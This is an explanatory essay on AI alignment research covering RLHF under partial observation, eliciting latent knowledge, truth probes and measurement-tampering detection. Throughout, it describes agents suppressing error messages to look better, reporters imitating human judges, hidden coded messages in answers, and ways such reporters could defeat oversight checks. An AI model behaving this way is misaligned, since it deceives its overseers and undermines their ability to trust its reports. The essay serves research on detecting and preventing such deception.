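In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, a model learns to predict their preferences, and the system trains to do what that model scores highly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens if people see only part of the behaviour. Each history s of the environment has a true return G(s), its total value to the judge. The judge receives an observation o, assigns a probability B(s | o) to each history, and expects a return of

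(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s).

The judge usually prefers the observation with the higher expected return, and does so more reliably the larger the difference. If the judge saw everything, enough comparisons would determine G up to an added constant, which has no effect on which behaviour is best. Standard RLHF assumes that this is the case. If the judge actually sees only O(s), and each history always produces the same observation, standard RLHF learns

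G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

Histories that look the same to the judge get the same score, so a common training method predictably reproduces the vault's problem.

Lang and colleagues measure how much the judge overestimates or underestimates the return of each history, and average this over the histories that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) produces. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if it increases the average overestimate and looks better to the judge. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average underestimate but has a lower true return. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

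Their theorem compares a policy that looks best but isn't with one that is best but looks worse. If observations are deterministic, the first policy must show at least one of the two faults relative to the second. The theorem leaves open how often this happens, and in some environments the policy that looks best is best.

One of their examples shows both faults. An agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a further software package. Success adds 10 and failure costs 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which makes a failure cost 6. If the log ends after the drivers, the judge can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Their formulas give these average returns:

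| Chance of success | Judge's suspicion of a hidden failure | Agent's choice | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Try CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Try CUDA openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

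In the first case, the agent should try CUDA openly, but hiding errors looks better to the judge. In the second, it should stop, but stopping looks like a hidden failure, so the agent shows it has nothing to hide by attempting an installation that will probably fail. Making the judge more suspicious therefore replaces the first fault with the second. A perfectly rational judge who knew the agent's policy would prevent both, because the apparent and true averages would be equal. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and such a judge could give correct feedback without looking at the log.

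### One rating, three unknown values

Now suppose the designer knows what the judge believes. In the vault, let a judge who sees a diamond on the screen believe with probability 0.90 that the real diamond is there, with probability 0.06 that it is a glass copy, and with probability 0.04 that someone has stolen it and looped the camera. (These are invented figures for a warier judge than the vault's original prior would produce.) The judge rates the scene by its expected value. Since the real diamond is worth 1 and the other outcomes are worth 0, the rating is 0.90. The designer doesn't know these values and can only write

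0.90 v_real + 0.06 v_glass + 0.04 v_loop = 0.90.

The true values (1, 0, 0) satisfy this equation, but so do (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which standard training would assign, and (0.9, 0, 2.25), which make looping the camera the best outcome. Collecting more ratings of the same scene only gives the same equation again.

A second observation channel can supply more equations. Suppose the judge now also sees the result of the scratch test, which the real diamond passes 99% of the time and each of the other two states 1% of the time. Alternatively, a visitor reports whether the pedestal holds a diamond, a piece of glass or nothing. The visitor is right 90% of the time and gives each of the two wrong answers 5% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the judge's new beliefs:

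| What the judge learns | Real | Glass | Looped | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch test passed | 0.9989 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Scratch test failed | 0.083 | 0.550 | 0.367 | 0.083 |
| Visitor reports a diamond | 0.994 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.994 |
| Visitor reports glass | 0.446 | 0.535 | 0.020 | 0.446 |
| Visitor reports nothing there | 0.536 | 0.036 | 0.429 | 0.536 |

The scratch test isn't enough to determine all three values. Its two equations fix the value of the real diamond at 1, but the two fakes pass the test equally often, so the judge always considers glass one and a half times as likely as a loop. The ratings therefore fix only a weighted average of the fakes' values. The values (1, −2, 3) still fit, and a planner that used them would loop the camera. The original equation doesn't help, because it is an average of the two new ones.

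The visitor's three reports give three independent equations, and only (1, 0, 0) satisfies them all. The judge never becomes sure of a theft, and she thinks the diamond is probably there even after hearing that the pedestal is empty. Her ratings still determine the values because the designer knows how unsure she is.

The other way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that value depends only on whether the diamond is present. The first equation then becomes

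0.90 v_present + 0.10 v_absent = 0.90.

Two values are still unknown, and 0 for presence and 9 for absence would fit. One rating of a visibly empty pedestal determines both. The judge gives it 0, so absence is worth 0 and presence is worth 1. The scratch test would now be enough as well. The most attractive feature of the approach is that the judge has condemned only a theft she could see, yet the designer can apply her judgment to thefts she would miss.

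### What remains ambiguous

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the designer knows the judge's beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. Another return function fits the feedback equally well if and only if it has the form

G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the judge's beliefs for every observation, so that no comparison can reveal it. It must also be possible to produce G′ by giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards over time, because the theory assumes that returns arise in this way. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity.

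If observations are deterministic and two histories look the same, as a real outcome and a convincing fake do, there are fewer observations than histories, and so fewer equations than unknowns. The first condition alone then cannot rule out every G′. Ruling out more of them takes the second condition or some other assumption about what people value, like the one about the diamond's presence.

Even with a perfect model of the judge, the rewards in the CUDA example remain ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the two rewards. A learner could still give a very high reward to installing with errors suppressed, offset by a low reward for installing without suppressing them. In a similar example about installing NumPy, a Python package, the ambiguity disappears because the same states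 also occur in histories that the judge can identify.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples in simulation, with two settings each. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy all four times. Training that used the judge's true beliefs chose the best policy three times. It failed in one setting of the CUDA example, where the theory predicts ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed its success in the other CUDA setting to luck. The judge was a program whose beliefs the experimenters had written, so these tests show how much a correct belief model helps, but not whether anyone can build one.

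### Beliefs about features

Nobody looks at a log and assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this, and Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether code contains a security flaw. For each history s, λᵢ(s) is the true strength of feature i. For each observation o, εᵢ(o) is the strength that the judge believes it has. If Rᵢ is the value of the feature, then

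true return = Σᵢ λᵢ(s) Rᵢ and rating = Σᵢ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ.

The designer uses the ratings to solve for R and then applies it to the true features. This determines every return if each possible history's true feature list is a weighted sum of feature lists that the judge believes for some observations. If R is unrestricted, this condition is also necessary.

The condition doesn't require accurate beliefs. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a judge rates blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in an otherwise valid-looking block. If the judge never notices a vulnerability anywhere, the ratings are compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. But if the judge also rates a second block that seems equally valid and recognises that it is vulnerable, the difference between the two ratings is the value of a vulnerability. The judge can still miss the flaw in the first block,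 as long as every kind of problem that can occur is one the judge sometimes *believes* has occurred. Observations can include simulated situations, so the owners of the vault could stage a theft to find out what the judge thinks of it.

Knowledge about values can replace some of these observations. Lang and Forré describe a hand and a button on a grid of four squares, which the judge sees only from below. They assume that only pressing the button can earn a reward. If they also assume that the scene's orientation doesn't affect the reward, the judge's feedback determines the returns completely; otherwise some ambiguity remains. The assumption about the diamond's presence works the same way, and it is only as good as the designer's understanding of what the owners want. For example, an owner who also cared about working cameras would need another feature.

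### Getting the beliefs right

The main objection is that the designer needs to know the judge's beliefs, and the ratings can't supply both beliefs and values. A rating of 0.90 could come from someone who is 90% sure of having something worth 1, or from someone certain of having something worth 0.90. Lang and Forré also point out that one trivial belief model always fits. Its only feature is "goodness", and it records how good each history is and how good the judge thinks each observation is. To write it down, the designer would already have to know the values the model was supposed to reveal, so a useful model has to be easier to obtain than those values.

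The model of the judge's beliefs also has to be accurate, but how accurate depends on the observations. Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity. Their bound gets weaker when different observations lead to similar beliefs. Suppose value depends only on whether the diamond is present, and two guards who are 90% and 88% sure of it give ratings of 0.90 and 0.88. If the designer overestimates the second guard's confidence by four percentage points, at 92%, the inferred values are 0.8 for presence and 1.8 for absence, so the planner prefers theft. If the second observation is a visibly empty pedestal instead, the same four-point error about the first guard (94% in place of 90%) only lowers the value of presence to about 0.96.

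Lang and Forré relax the requirement for exact knowledge. A designer can use a substitute model that *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true one can. If the substitute leaves no ambiguity, it leads to the correct returns. It doesn't have to use the judge's features, as long as some linear map turns its features into the judge's, for beliefs as well as for facts. The designer doesn't have to find this map.

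They propose, without testing it, to take both halves of the substitute from a large AI model. The model's internal state when it reads a full history would stand in for the true features. For the judge's beliefs, they suggest three options:

- If the judge simply lacks information, give the same model only what the judge saw.
- If the judge also lacks skill, instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or fine-tune it to do so.
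- Use an earlier version of the model from partway through training, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as the judge.

The designer would then train a linear function to predict ratings from the imitation of the judge's beliefs, and apply that function to the internal state of the model that reads full histories.

Lang and Forré call the imitation of beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. It could fail in the vault if the model detects a repeated pattern of noise in the looped footage that the judge missed. Its supposed copy of the judge's beliefs would then include the theft, but the rating would still be 0.90. The function can fit this rating, along with the low one for a visibly empty pedestal, by rewarding whatever *looks* safe to a person, as the human simulator does. Instructing the model to think like a person may change only what it writes. Lang and Forré cite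 evidence that a model's internal state can reveal whether a statement is true even when its output is false. They also cite a model trained to predict human choices whose internal state predicted human brain activity, so imitation may sometimes extend beyond the output.

Even with a perfect copy of the judge's beliefs, the designer would still need the system to represent everything the judge cares about. For example, to apply "absence is worth 0" to an attack that exploits the physics of transistors, the system must represent the fact that the diamond is gone. Lang and Forré assume that a capable enough model will represent all such facts in a suitable form. They admit this is a strong assumption, since a judge may care whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven mathematical conjecture, is true. Lang and colleagues suggest that people could instead question the AI system about the facts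 that matter to them. This might make a model of the judge's beliefs unnecessary, but someone would then have to translate the system's own beliefs into human terms.

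## Asking what the predictor itself knows

A designer who questions the predictor about the facts is also grouping world states by its internal state. Two world states with the same verdict then belong in different groups if that internal state encodes different conclusions about the diamond in each. This works only if the predictor represents the distinction internally and somebody can read it out correctly.

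Christiano and colleagues think the predictor knows the footage is looped, because it can't forecast that footage correctly without taking the loop into account. They don't claim to define knowledge, but they say a predictor clearly knows a fact in cases like this one, where some feature of its computation improves its forecasts by reliably tracking the fact.

The argument applies better to the loop than to the theft. Once the recording is playing, the screen looks the same whether the thief takes the diamond or gives up and goes home, so the predictor can learn to predict the footage without working out which happened. Learning about the loop may be enough for the owners, who can reject any plan that cuts the camera off from the room. A hard fake is a less favourable case, because the camera may never show anything that depends on whether the stone is real. Christiano and colleagues think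 that a predictor that foresees the swap very likely understands that the diamond is gone. But it would have to learn this from following the plan, since it doesn't need to know it to predict the footage.

### Two reporters in two small nets

Suppose the predictor's Bayes net has three variables besides the plan: the object on the pedestal (diamond, glass or nothing), the camera feed (live or looped), and the footage (a stone or an empty pedestal). The plan influences the object and the feed, which together determine the footage. The footage shows a stone if the feed is looped or if the pedestal holds a diamond or glass.

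The owner's net has only two variables, whether the diamond is in the room and what the footage shows. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that the diamond is there. She expects the footage to show a stone 99% of the time if the diamond is there and 1% of the time if it isn't.

The direct translator connects the nets with one rule: the diamond is in the room if the predictor's object is "diamond". The human simulator takes only the footage from the predictor and applies Bayes' rule in the owner's net. If the footage shows a stone, the probability that the diamond is there is

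(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.999,

so it answers "yes". If the footage shows an empty pedestal, the probability is about 0.08, and it answers "no".

| Object and feed | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, live | Stone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing, live | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| Glass, live | Stone | No | Yes | No |
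| Nothing, looped | Stone | No | Yes | No |

The owners have labels they trust for only the first two rows, where both reporters are right and so have zero loss. Correct labels for the other two rows would distinguish the reporters, but producing them for every kind of fake runs into the same cost problem that stopped assisted research.

### When no variable means "diamond"

The translator in this example needs only one rule because the predictor has a variable with the value "diamond". A predictor that learned its own way of forecasting footage may have no such variable. Christiano and colleagues consider several forms of this ontology mismatch. The predictor might model the world as atoms while people think about solid objects, which they consider a simple example but an unlikely case. It might also skip a level that people care about, for instance by forecasting events from principles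 of sociology without representing what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which people would not recognise the predictor's working parts as abstractions. They note that large language models already contain many computations that researchers can't recognise, along with some that they can.

The answer to "is the diamond in the room?" may still depend on the predictor's variables, but the translator must now compute it from a great many of them. The translator is now the map φ that de Blanc needed to transfer a utility function from one model to another. Questioning the predictor therefore doesn't solve the original translation problem, because the human simulator is another map that gives the same answers as φ in every easy case.

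### Penalties on the human simulator

If the data can't favour the translator, training might still favour it because of how it is built. Training can minimise the errors on the questions plus a penalty for some undesirable property of the reporter. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, training selects the one with the smaller penalty, however small the difference.

An obvious option is to penalise complexity, because a human simulator has to contain the owner's whole model of the world, while a translator only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. Designers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for each question, since a simulator would need the whole human model to answer even one. But the translator grows with the predictor, while the human model stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that has to report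 how many people are in a room. As the predictor moves from modelling rigid bodies to molecules, then atoms, then fields, each step adds another layer of definitions, and the translator may eventually be longer than the simulator.

A penalty on computation time is more promising. The simulator must reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator may only have to look up something the predictor has already worked out. A very large predictor also weakens this advantage. If it has 10¹³ variables, almost any answer may require consulting many of them. However, the translator reuses inferences the predictor had to make anyway, and a larger predictor gives it more to reuse. The simulator has to make its own inferences, which could take a lot of computation if the training questions require difficult reasoning. The counterexample assumes that they don't, or that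 neither reporter can answer the difficult ones, such as those that require decrypting a message. Christiano and colleagues say this leaves much more hope than their earlier counterexamples, because someone might design a dataset on which translation is clearly the fastest way to answer.

The reporters also differ in which of the predictor's values they read. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that needs the footage to answer may be the simulator. Designers could penalize a reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads and for its own computation, so that it can't reduce the penalty by reading the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work. In the example of the thief who hides a theft behind a screen that later rips, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also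 worked out whether anything on camera will reveal it.

The order can also be reversed. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and who will then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the owners are certain to see nothing wrong, but the theft may or may not happen. A reporter could save computation by stopping once it establishes that either the diamond will be safe or the owners will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors it. The reporter would then call the diamond safe before the predictor had worked out whether the robber takes it.

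Another penalty relies on a translator working with only one particular predictor. The translator might test whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, so its answers would become gibberish if someone rearranged the variables. The simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way, so designers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when connected to any other. Memorising this is easy if the predictor follows simple rules, as a simulation of physics does no matter how many atoms it contains.

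Designers can also check whether answers to different questions are consistent. Suppose two plans involve nearly the same actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably reporting what people can see. To pass many such checks, a bad reporter would have to give consistent answers across cases it can't anticipate, and answering honestly might take the least computation. Christiano and colleagues still suspect that some set of false answers would always pass, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. They also think finding those answers could take little computation, since the difficulty depends mostly on the human model and doesn't grow with the predictor. They describe this argument as far from conclusive.

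### Answers that vary for the wrong reason

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, offered prizes for further ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each family.

One family of methods rewards reporters for being sensitive to the predictor's internal state, because only the translator answers differently for the real diamond and the looped camera. Designers might favour a reporter whose answers are hard to predict, or change when that state changes.

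A bad reporter can get this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the result of a simulated dice roll. It estimates how probable a person would find each explanation of the footage, then uses the seed to choose one in proportion to those probabilities. In easy cases, a person would be almost certain of the correct explanation, so the reporter nearly always picks it and does well in training. The wary judge from earlier, who sees a stone on the screen, thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond is real. The reporter therefore answers "yes" in about 90% of the states with such footage and "no" in the rest, regardless of where the diamond is.

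Combining these answers with the verdicts splits the judgment groups, but the split is useless because each new group contains about the same mixture of diamonds and fakes as the group it came from. A planner can get a "yes" by making small changes to its camera loop until the seed produces one, and nine out of ten versions will work.

Many entrants tried to rule out such empty variation by rewarding answers that help another AI system, for example to guess the predictor's activations (the numbers its network computes internally), since random answers are hard to use. But a reporter could hide a coded message in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Designers can remove differences in wording and require the answers to be consistent, but people's observations still leave some facts unsettled, including whether anyone tampered with the camera, and a reporter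 could encode its message in its answers about those. The Alignment Research Center considered it substantially more pessimistic to assume that a reporter would do this, and gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated. The best proposals based on sensitivity received honourable mentions.

Another idea is to penalize answers that change abruptly when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. For example, a thief might hide a theft by raising a screen that shows a film of the room. He takes one second on his first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the camera. The theft is almost the same as on the ninth attempt, but the simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "safe". The penalty would catch the simulator if similar internal states always represented similar worlds. But if the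 predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the internal state slightly and the world it describes a great deal, so an honest translator's answers would also have to change abruptly.

Other entrants wanted to test the reporter by intervening on the predictor. They would make the smallest change to its internal state that turns an answer from "no" to "yes", rerun the later computation, and see whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. A bad reporter can defeat this test by monitoring one fixed part of the predictor. As long as that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If the test alters that part, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded description of an imaginary situation and answers as a person there would. Altering that part is also the smallest change that works, so it is the change the test makes, and the reporter's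 other answers still make sense.

Starting with a simple predictor might help, because translation could be the easiest way to answer questions about it. Designers would then make the predictor more powerful in small steps and penalise only how much the reporter changes at each step. This resembles a common hope in machine learning that small updates are enough to keep a system honest if it was trained to be honest early on. The approach fails if the predictor develops an entirely new way of forecasting. Even while the new method has little influence on the forecasts, a translator needs a completely new mapping to interpret it, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The resulting reporter would be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and imitate people on the rest.

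Most of these counterexamples assume that imitating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. They show that this *could* defeat a penalty, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether there was a fundamental obstacle or just a series of technical ones, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

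### Probes on models that give wrong answers

Language models can be used to test whether truth is easy to read from a real network when its output is false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contained "Alice". The researchers then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, to recognise correct answers in the truthful contexts, and applied them in the untruthful ones.

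This reproduces an important part of the reporter problem. In the truthful contexts, a probe could learn either whether an answer is correct or whether the model is about to give it, because the two coincide until Bob appears. Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Their best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. On questions harder than those in its training data, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.53 in untruthful contexts and 0.87 in truthful ones.

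The probes worked best in the middle layers, while later layers sometimes followed the false output. This gives some support for penalising reporters that read values close to the final prediction. But the probe had to avoid tracking the model's own next answer, and a human simulator may be harder to avoid. The experimenters had also trained the model to give the correct answers in some contexts, so it certainly had a reason to represent them in human terms, whereas nobody has given a footage predictor the same reason to represent diamonds.

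Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, but they recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. The model was concealing something, as in the vault, but the secret was an ordinary word. *Split Personality Training* (2026) makes the model the reporter by training a second persona inside it with direct access to its internal states. This approach is supported partly by evidence that a model explains its own computations better than other models explain them. Better access would not by itself make the persona a translator, because a persona that imitates people can have the same access.

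### Looking for labels that fit together

Mallen and colleagues' best probe needed correct labels for its training questions. Unsupervised elicitation tries to do without labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of true/false labels that a pretrained model finds coherent as a whole. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives a set of labels D the score

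U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label when predicting it from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty for contradictions, labelling everything "true" can score well, because each label is then easy to predict from the rest.

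The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model predicts is most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps the change if the score falls, but does so less often as the search continues. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. They compare the results with training on correct labels, with training on ordinary human labels, and with contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older method that looks for a probe that gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

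| Task | Internal coherence | Correct labels | Human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Recognising true answers despite common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Telling which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

People get only about 60% on the blog task, so the method can bring out something that human judgment misses. The result on misconceptions is also encouraging, because the search mostly found the truth even though labels that followed popular belief could also have been coherent. But this result may not carry over to an attack on the vault that no human understands, because nobody has written about such an attack, while many people have written that the misconceptions are wrong.

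Coherence alone doesn't favour truth over appearance. In the small vault example, the human simulator's answers never contradict each other, and each is easy to predict from the others once the model has picked up the pattern "looks safe". The method should find whichever concept comes more naturally to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this limit with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing would lead the model to connect quality with the sun, and the method did no better than guessing.

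### When another feature is easier to find than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested unsupervised methods in less convenient conditions. It also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. This is much like the owners' original plan for the reporter. The tests used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

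In one experiment, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a math problem, and the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This sentence lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation marks to a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think that the professor's opinion lowers accuracy the most because it stands out most to the model. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

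The professor is the closest thing to a human simulator in these experiments, since a method that follows him reports what a person believes. But he is wrong about half the time, so anyone with the correct answers can see the effect. In the vault's original prior, the judges are wrong about 1% of the time, so even someone who found the pattern "what people believe" would have trouble telling it from the truth.

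This rarity can make training harder. Canavan and colleagues trained methods to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, on sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. Only easy-to-hard generalization exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, and the imbalance didn't affect it because it learned from a separate set of easy questions. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, for which other methods could reach 0.75 on balanced data. Imbalance wasn't always harmful on math problems, where some probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, though they did much worse when every solution was right. The vault resembles the harmful case, because nearly all of its training footage would show a real diamond.

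Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political value judgments that have no factual answer. A good method would be confident about the math and unsure about the politics. They measured what share of the variation in all the scores came from differences among the math scores. A method that treats both kinds of statement alike gets 50%, and no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%. A reporter with this fault might answer confidently about a diamond when the camera is showing looped footage, even if the predictor had never computed what happened to the diamond.

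Combining several probes, or mixing unsupervised training with easy labelled questions, helped in some tests but not in others. Canavan and colleagues did not run internal coherence maximization. They used a method that needs less computation, which repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it and which earlier work had found about as accurate. They also left out methods that fine-tune the model. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about Wen and colleagues' method, but they don't test it directly.

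None of these experiments included a planner that searches for cases in which the reporter wrongly answers "yes". The math solutions, blog posts and political statements existed before anyone built a probe to classify them, whereas the vault's planner would choose its plans based on the probe's answers. The experimenters also had correct labels, which let them discover the failures. As Canavan and colleagues point out, people most need these methods where no such labels exist, so failures there could go unnoticed.

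## Tracking how the measurements came about

Questioning the predictor is hard mainly because someone has to translate its conclusions into human terms. Asking only whether the measurements look good for the usual reason requires less translation.

The Alignment Research Center gives a small example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. One sensor watches the cell at (25, 25) and another watches the cell at (75, 75). In the training data, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, it is because one glider has travelled between them. Two separate gliders with the right timing would produce the same readings, but a model that predicts the readings by simulating the grid computes different things in each case.

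On this view, the grouping should predict both the measurements and the causal route that led to them. The real diamond and the looped camera both lead to "safe", but one does so through light reflected from a diamond and the other through a recording, so they belong in different groups. The owners also know which group to prefer, because it contains the cases they already trust.

### Explaining the normal case

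The Alignment Research Center calls its version of this idea mechanistic anomaly detection. It starts from a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. The predicted footage in these situations follows a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form the image of a stone, the views from different cameras agree with each other, and the stone looks the same from one moment to the next.

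The proposal needs an explanation for why each frame resembles the last. The explanation can refer only to the network's internal numbers and its inputs, so it can't be that training made the predictor match reality. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that photons reflect off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes between frames.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same, but the explanation no longer covers it because the arrangement of atoms has changed. The image is stable only because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. The explanation also doesn't cover a looped camera, which no longer records photons from the pedestal. It would fail even for a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances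 can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. This replica would pass any test of hardness, shine or weight, though its history could still reveal the swap.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while this method looks for unusual processing. How strange a plan looks does not show whether it keeps the diamond on camera in the normal way.

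The proposal's biggest gap is that nobody has an adequate definition of "explanation". Proof is too strict a standard, because nobody expects to prove from a complex network's weights that objects stay where they are. The Alignment Research Center has been trying to formalise a weaker kind of argument that further considerations can overturn. It also thinks there is a good chance that finding the explanations will be impossible, even with a definition.

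Even if explanations were available, the owners would have to decide which parts to trust. Carefully chosen training cases may still have a small probability of tampering, so the best explanation of the good footage may include tampering. The owners may not know which reasons for the good footage are bad, but they may know that the bad ones account for at most a share ε of it. They can then call a set of reasons *plausibly good* if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of that footage, and flag a new case if any plausibly good set fails to explain it.

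| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Flagged if ε = 0.002 | Flagged if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.950 | No | No |
| An alarm scares the thief away | 0.040 | No | No |
| The lock holds | 0.009 | No | Yes |
| The sensors give a false reading | 0.001 | Yes | Yes |

With ε at 0.002, the owners can leave out only one reason, the false reading. With ε at 0.01, they can also leave out the lock, so they flag an honest success. The Alignment Research Center considers such false alarms mild and manageable. The owners could choose their training cases more carefully to justify a smaller ε, or ask the system for plans that rely on each reason about as often as the trusted cases do.

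### Unusual but honest successes

The problem is more serious when a reason never occurs in the trusted cases, because the method flags it however small ε is. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault during training, and the system later stops a thief with a clever new defence. The diamond is safe, but not for the normal reason, so the detector may treat this plan with as much suspicion as one that tampers with the cameras, even though the owners built the system to stop thieves.

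The suggested remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In normal cases they agree because both readings depend on the diamond being in place. A clever defence changes *why* the diamond is in place, but the diamond still causes the readings in the usual way. A thief who tampers with both sensors produces the same two readings without the diamond. The owners could therefore find the nearest common cause of the two readings in normal cases, and check whether it also produced the readings in the new case.

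An explanation would have to account for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors in the trusted cases, and for each sensor's reading separately in the new case. Among the explanations that do both, the owners would pick the one that accounts for the least of the sensors' agreement in the new case.

- If a clever defence saved the diamond, the explanation needs the step from the defence to the diamond's safety, or it couldn't account for either reading. It also needs the step from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement, because the trusted cases depend on it. Together these steps explain the agreement, so the plan passes.
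- If a thief tampered with both sensors, the explanation can include the effect on each sensor but leave out the resulting agreement, which contributes almost nothing in the trusted cases. The agreement then remains unexplained, and the owners flag the plan.

The Alignment Research Center put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. The choice of sensors also matters. If the camera and the plate both report through one computer, tracing their readings back leads first to a shared cause at the computer instead of the diamond. An attack on that computer would then look like a new way of achieving a good result, so it would pass the check.

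### A vault written in Python

Researchers could run experiments without first defining explanation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets to test whether simple methods can tell real outcomes from fakes. Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements so that they indicate an outcome that did not occur.

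Each dataset has two parts. In the trusted set, every measurement matches the truth. In the untrusted set, an example whose measurements are all favourable is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it didn't. A detector can learn from the texts, the measurements, and which set each example came from, but it has no access to the truth about untrusted examples. Its score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

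This split imitates a plausible way of training an AI system. At first the system copies human demonstrations, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering. Later it is trained to get good measurements and may start taking actions that nobody understands.

One dataset represents the vault as a Python list that starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each run code, and the program then prints the highest shine in the list, the highest hardness, and a description of the contents. A diamond has a shine and a hardness of 5.

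| Step | Real positive | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Protector | Adds shiny glass at the end of the list | Adds a rock as hard as diamond at the front, and rewrites two functions so that the shine is always 5 and the description always mentions a diamond |
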